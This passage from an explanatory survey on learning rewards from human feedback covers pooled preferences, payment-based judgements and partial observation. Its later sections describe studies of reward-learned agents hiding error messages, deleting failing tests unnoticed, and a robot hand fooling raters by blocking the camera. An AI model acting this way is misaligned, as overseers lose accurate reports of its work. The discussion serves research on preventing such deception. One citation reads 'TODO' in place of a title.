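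The same cancellation affects populations that are not evenly split. Replacing two people with opposite weights with two indifferent people never changes the data. Binary choices can therefore show at most by how much each kind of person outnumbers their opposites.

Suppose the only feature is length, which is 0 for a short answer, 1 for a medium answer and 2 for a long answer. In a divided town, 60 per cent of people have a weight of 2 on length and 40 per cent have a weight of −2. In an easy-going town, 20 per cent have a weight of 2 and the rest have a weight of 0.

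| Question | Divided town | Easy-going town |
|---|---|---|
| Long or medium? | 57.6% choose long | 57.6% choose long |
| Long or short? | 59.6% choose long | 59.6% choose long |
| Long, medium or short? | 11.7% choose medium | 29.0% choose medium |
| Long or short, asked twice? | 3.5% change their answer | 40.7% change their answer |

The choice among three answers separates the towns because people with strong views in either direction avoid the middle answer. Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 econometrics theorem by Fox and colleagues that generalises this. Under mild conditions, one choice among three options from each of infinitely many people is enough to identify f, as long as the options' features vary enough. Each person only has to name their favourite, not rank all three.

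Whether the difference matters depends on what the developer wants. The average weight is 0.4 in both towns, so a developer who wants to maximise the average reward should write long answers in both. But in the divided town, 40 per cent of people each get 4 less reward from a long answer than from a short one. A developer who wants to limit the largest loss to any group should write medium answers there, because nobody loses more than 2 with them. In the easy-going town, nobody loses anything with long answers.

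Chidambaram and colleagues aim for this kind of fairness. Their method starts with several copies of the language model, one for each assumed group. It estimates how likely each person is to belong to each group, retrains each group's copy with more weight on that group's likely members, and repeats. A second algorithm combines the copies into one model that keeps the largest loss to any group small. They report that choices among three answers worked better than choices between two in their experiments.

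Finding the groups can be difficult with realistic amounts of data. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) tested a similar clustering method and found that assuming two groups improved on ordinary RLHF, but that performance got worse with three or five. The paper suggests that each group may have had too little data, or that the algorithm may have settled on a poor solution.

The last row of the table suggests another remedy, which is to ask the same person twice. Provided people don't remember their first choice, this shows whether an even split comes from stable disagreement or from people who choose almost at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity without assuming a particular form for people's rewards. It also considers people who have no preference but must pick an answer, and it proposes repeated questions and an option to abstain. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025),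 in *TODO*, similarly let people declare a tie. They call this "ternary" feedback, though people still compare only two answers.

### When the average is also out of reach

The two towns happen to have the same average preference, but pooled choices do not generally determine the average. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer answer A by 1 and 30 per cent prefer answer B by 5. About 51.4 per cent of choices then favour A, although people prefer B by 0.8 on average. The data would look the same if everyone preferred A by 0.055.

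*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, in general, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. It also shows that DPO follows the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes the same outcome for a pooled Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data, and proposes recording how long people take to choose. Response times cost almost nothing to collect, but the developer needs a model of how they relate to preference strength.

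Information about who answered also helps. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, even minimal information about annotators can improve results substantially, and with full feedback from every type of user, a method can learn the best single policy. Many projects could get some of this information by keeping anonymous identifiers that link each person's answers.

*The Sign Estimator* changes only the loss function used to fit the reward. With 200,000 comparisons, this reduced the angle between the estimated and true average preferences from about 63 degrees to 41. That is a large improvement for a small change, but the estimate is still far from the true average. Pooled comparisons are consistent with many different average preferences, so a method that uses only those comparisons has to rely on assumptions about how preferences vary.

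*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) may help developers decide where to ask richer questions. It estimates a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. In a simulated test, it correctly gave wide ranges to the options whose value depended on information missing from the data. A wide range does not show whether people disagree or choose erratically, but developers could use it to decide which questions to repeat.

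### How much better is the better answer?

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proves that rankings of answers cannot always identify the best language model. Suppose one model gives the correct dose but writes a flat poem, and another gives the wrong dose but writes a good poem. Two developers who rank the answers identically may still want different models, so no algorithm that uses only their rankings can suit both.

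The paper also lists exactly which changes to a reward are harmless if a developer ranks models by their total reward over all prompts. Two rewards rank all models the same way if and only if

r₁(x, y) = a r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The constant b can differ between prompts, but the scale a must be the same for all of them. In the table of doses and poems, the first model leads by 3 on the dose prompt and trails by 2 on the poem prompt, so it is better overall. If the scale of the dose prompt were a third as large, the first model would lead by only 1 there and would be worse overall.

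Noisy comparisons could in principle reveal the scale of the reward, but the researchers doubt that error rates measure how much an improvement matters. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, which is too few to measure an error rate.

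They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The reward model then has to match these amounts:

minimise the sum of (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is the amount a person would pay to get y′ instead of y. They prove that, with data on every prompt and pair of answers, this always leads to the best available model. The proof assumes that the payments are accurate and that each extra pound is worth the same to the person.

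The researchers then collected over 25,000 such judgements from five people on answers from two public datasets. The five reported that each judgement took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than an ordinary comparison. A reward trained on the payments predicted new payments with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices alone. This suggests that the amounts are not just noise, though people could be consistent in what they say they would pay even if those amounts don't measure what matters to them.

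They tested the new data in three ways:

- **Small models that people could compare directly.** The researchers chose pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so people could say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on payments favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and payments led to the right choice in 92 per cent of those.
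- **Simulated payments.** An existing reward model supplied the payments for training a language model with 7 billion parameters. The result had a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO. This is close to a best case, because the simulated payments were exact.
- **Real payments.** The researchers trained the same language model on their new dataset. On new examples, it favoured the preferred answer about as often as DPO did, 51.6 against 51.1 per cent. When they weighted the examples by payment, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. On matters of style, DPO did better, by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent.

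The first test is the most convincing because people judged the outcome that the theorem is about. The third shows the expected trade-off of some style for getting important things right. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, the win rate rose from 3.8 to 5.9 per cent. That is 55 per cent more wins, but both models still lost nearly every comparison.

The payments were hypothetical. The researchers also divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on a common scale. This is harmless for one person because it only changes *a*, but for a group it assumes that the typical improvement matters equally to everyone. The paper avoids this problem by treating the preferences as those of a single developer, so it doesn't address the disagreements in the divided town.

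### When people see only part of what happened

Language models increasingly run commands and browse websites, and the people who judge their work may see only a summary of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what a reward model learns when people see only part of each run. It assumes that people form beliefs about what happened from what they observe, then make Boltzmann choices based on the average return under those beliefs. Ordinary RLHF ignores how people form these beliefs and learns how good each run looks to them.

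In one of their examples, an assistant tries to install some software and can hide any error messages. Suppose a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A person who sees a log without errors thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90 per cent chance that it didn't try. They therefore value the log at −0.6 on average, which is better than −5, so RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. If they thought the chance of a hidden failure was 90 per cent, they would value the log at −5.4, and RLHF would favour showing the failure instead.

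Lang and colleagues prove that failures of this kind follow a pattern. Assume that the same events always produce the same observation. Take a policy that is best according to RLHF but not according to the true reward, and compare it with one that is truly best but not best according to RLHF. The policy from RLHF must then do at least one of two things:

- **Deceptive inflation:** it makes people overestimate its results by more on average, and looks better as a result.
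- **Overjustification:** it makes people underestimate its results by less on average, but earns a lower true return. For example, an assistant might produce a long log that nobody wants to read, just to prove that it did the work.

A developer who knows what people believe after each observation can correct for it. Even then, some ambiguity may remain. Lang and colleagues show that a return function G̃ fits unlimited comparisons if and only if

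G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where G is the true return function and c is a constant. The change G′ must come from some reward function and must average to zero under the person's beliefs for every possible observation.

This resembles the lift that goes to the roof or the basement, where behaviour revealed only the average. Suppose a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and people think there is a 20 per cent chance that it did. If they treat the log as worth 6, both kinds of success might be worth 6, or an ordinary success might be worth 0 and a success with suppressed errors 30, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6. A developer who picks the second reward will train the assistant to suppress errors, even with a perfect model of people's beliefs. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change the best policy even in the same environment.

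Showing people the commands in a few of the comparisons would help, because they could then judge the two kinds of success separately. Collecting more comparisons of the same logs would not help. Lang and colleagues mention work on mixing a small number of expensive, fully informed judgements with cheaper ones, and suggest letting people question the assistant about what it did.

They tested the correction on two small examples with a simulated person, using two settings for each. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in both settings where the theory predicted no remaining ambiguity, and in one of the two where some remained, a success they attribute to luck. They also prove that if no ambiguity remains, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned returns. This result is more encouraging than the misspecification theorems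 in the previous section, but it doesn't cover the ambiguity behind many of those theorems' worst cases.

### Choosing examples that people can judge

Nobody can write down a person's beliefs about every possible run of a complex system. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the assistant fixed a bug. The return of a run is a weighted sum of its real features, and a person's rating applies the same weights to the features they believe it has.

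The paper shows that the ratings determine the return of every run if each run's real features are a weighted sum of the features that people believe they see in the examples. This condition is also necessary if the developer cannot rule out any reward weights in advance.

The condition can help a developer choose examples. Suppose a coding assistant sometimes fixes a bug and sometimes deletes a failing test, and people never notice the deletions. If the first number in a pair records whether the bug was fixed and the second whether a test was deleted, people believe that every example is (1, 0) or (0, 0), so their ratings contain no information about deleted tests. If the developer adds one example where the deletion is obvious, people see (1, 1). Subtracting their rating for (1, 0) from their rating for (1, 1) gives the value of a deleted test. The developer can then score every run correctly,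 including those where people would have missed the deletion.

This works only if the developer can detect deleted tests and knows which ones people overlook. The paper relaxes the second requirement by allowing a broader model of people's beliefs, as long as it can represent everything the correct model can. It suggests building such a model from the internal features of large AI models. The paper does not test this proposal experimentally, and it assumes for simplicity that people give exact numerical ratings.

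Its account of a real case shows why the problem matters. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball using judgements from people who watched videos. The hand sometimes hovered between the camera and the ball, and people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. A second camera angle would have given them information that more videos from the first angle could not.

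### From theorems to datasets

Among these proposals, the payments are the clearest case of a theorem leading researchers to collect a new kind of data from people. The link is weaker for the others. The evidence for cross-prompt questions uses simulated labels, and the work on partial observation uses a simulated person. Chidambaram and colleagues recommend three-way choices, but the diagram of their training procedure still begins with binary ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the instructions, the form of the comparison and the choice of answers as "ballot design". This is a useful way to think about all these proposals, but it does not settle which ballot to use.

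Other work chooses which pairs to show without changing the form of the question. *Contextual Online Uncertainty-Aware Preference Learning for Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method that tries different pairs at first and later concentrates on the answers that seem best. It proves that the method's regret falls roughly as 1/√T after T rounds, close to the best possible rate. Ellis and colleagues' experiment on Reddit comments went further by choosing questions for their value in a new domain, although its preferences were simulated. Neither approach can identify a constant added to the reward for each prompt if every question compares answers to the same prompt.

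The theorems also assume far more data than reward models receive. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model, ranking language models and reward modelling. A public website that ranked 130 language models had 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical dataset for reward modelling, each answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each answer would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons.

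Reward models can work with so little data because they generalise from similar answers, but this also fills in the missing constants without anyone noticing. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which is the length of the prompt. That feature is the same for both answers in every comparison, so the comparisons give no information about its weight. The weight stays at its initial value, or shrinks to zero if the training method favours small weights. In a neural network, features of prompts and answers mix, so learning about the answers also shifts the constants. Sun and colleagues prove that a suitable network can learn differences in reward, but their bound is on the average error over the pairs that people compare. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the bound does not cover differences between prompts.

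A developer can look for this problem by training several reward models on the same data from different random starting points. If the models agree when comparing answers to the same prompt but disagree when comparing answers to different prompts, the data probably do not determine the constants. Agreement across prompts is less informative, because similar networks may learn the same constants even when the data do not determine them.

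Labels from AI systems make many of these questions affordable. An AI labeller can compare any two answers, answer the same question repeatedly and read a log of any length. The resulting data may identify the labeller's reward very precisely, but that reward may not match what people want. If the labeller itself learned from same-prompt comparisons, its answers to cross-prompt questions will reflect whatever constants its training happened to produce. A reward model trained on those answers will reproduce the constants consistently, so the check with several random starting points will no longer reveal that they didn't come from people.
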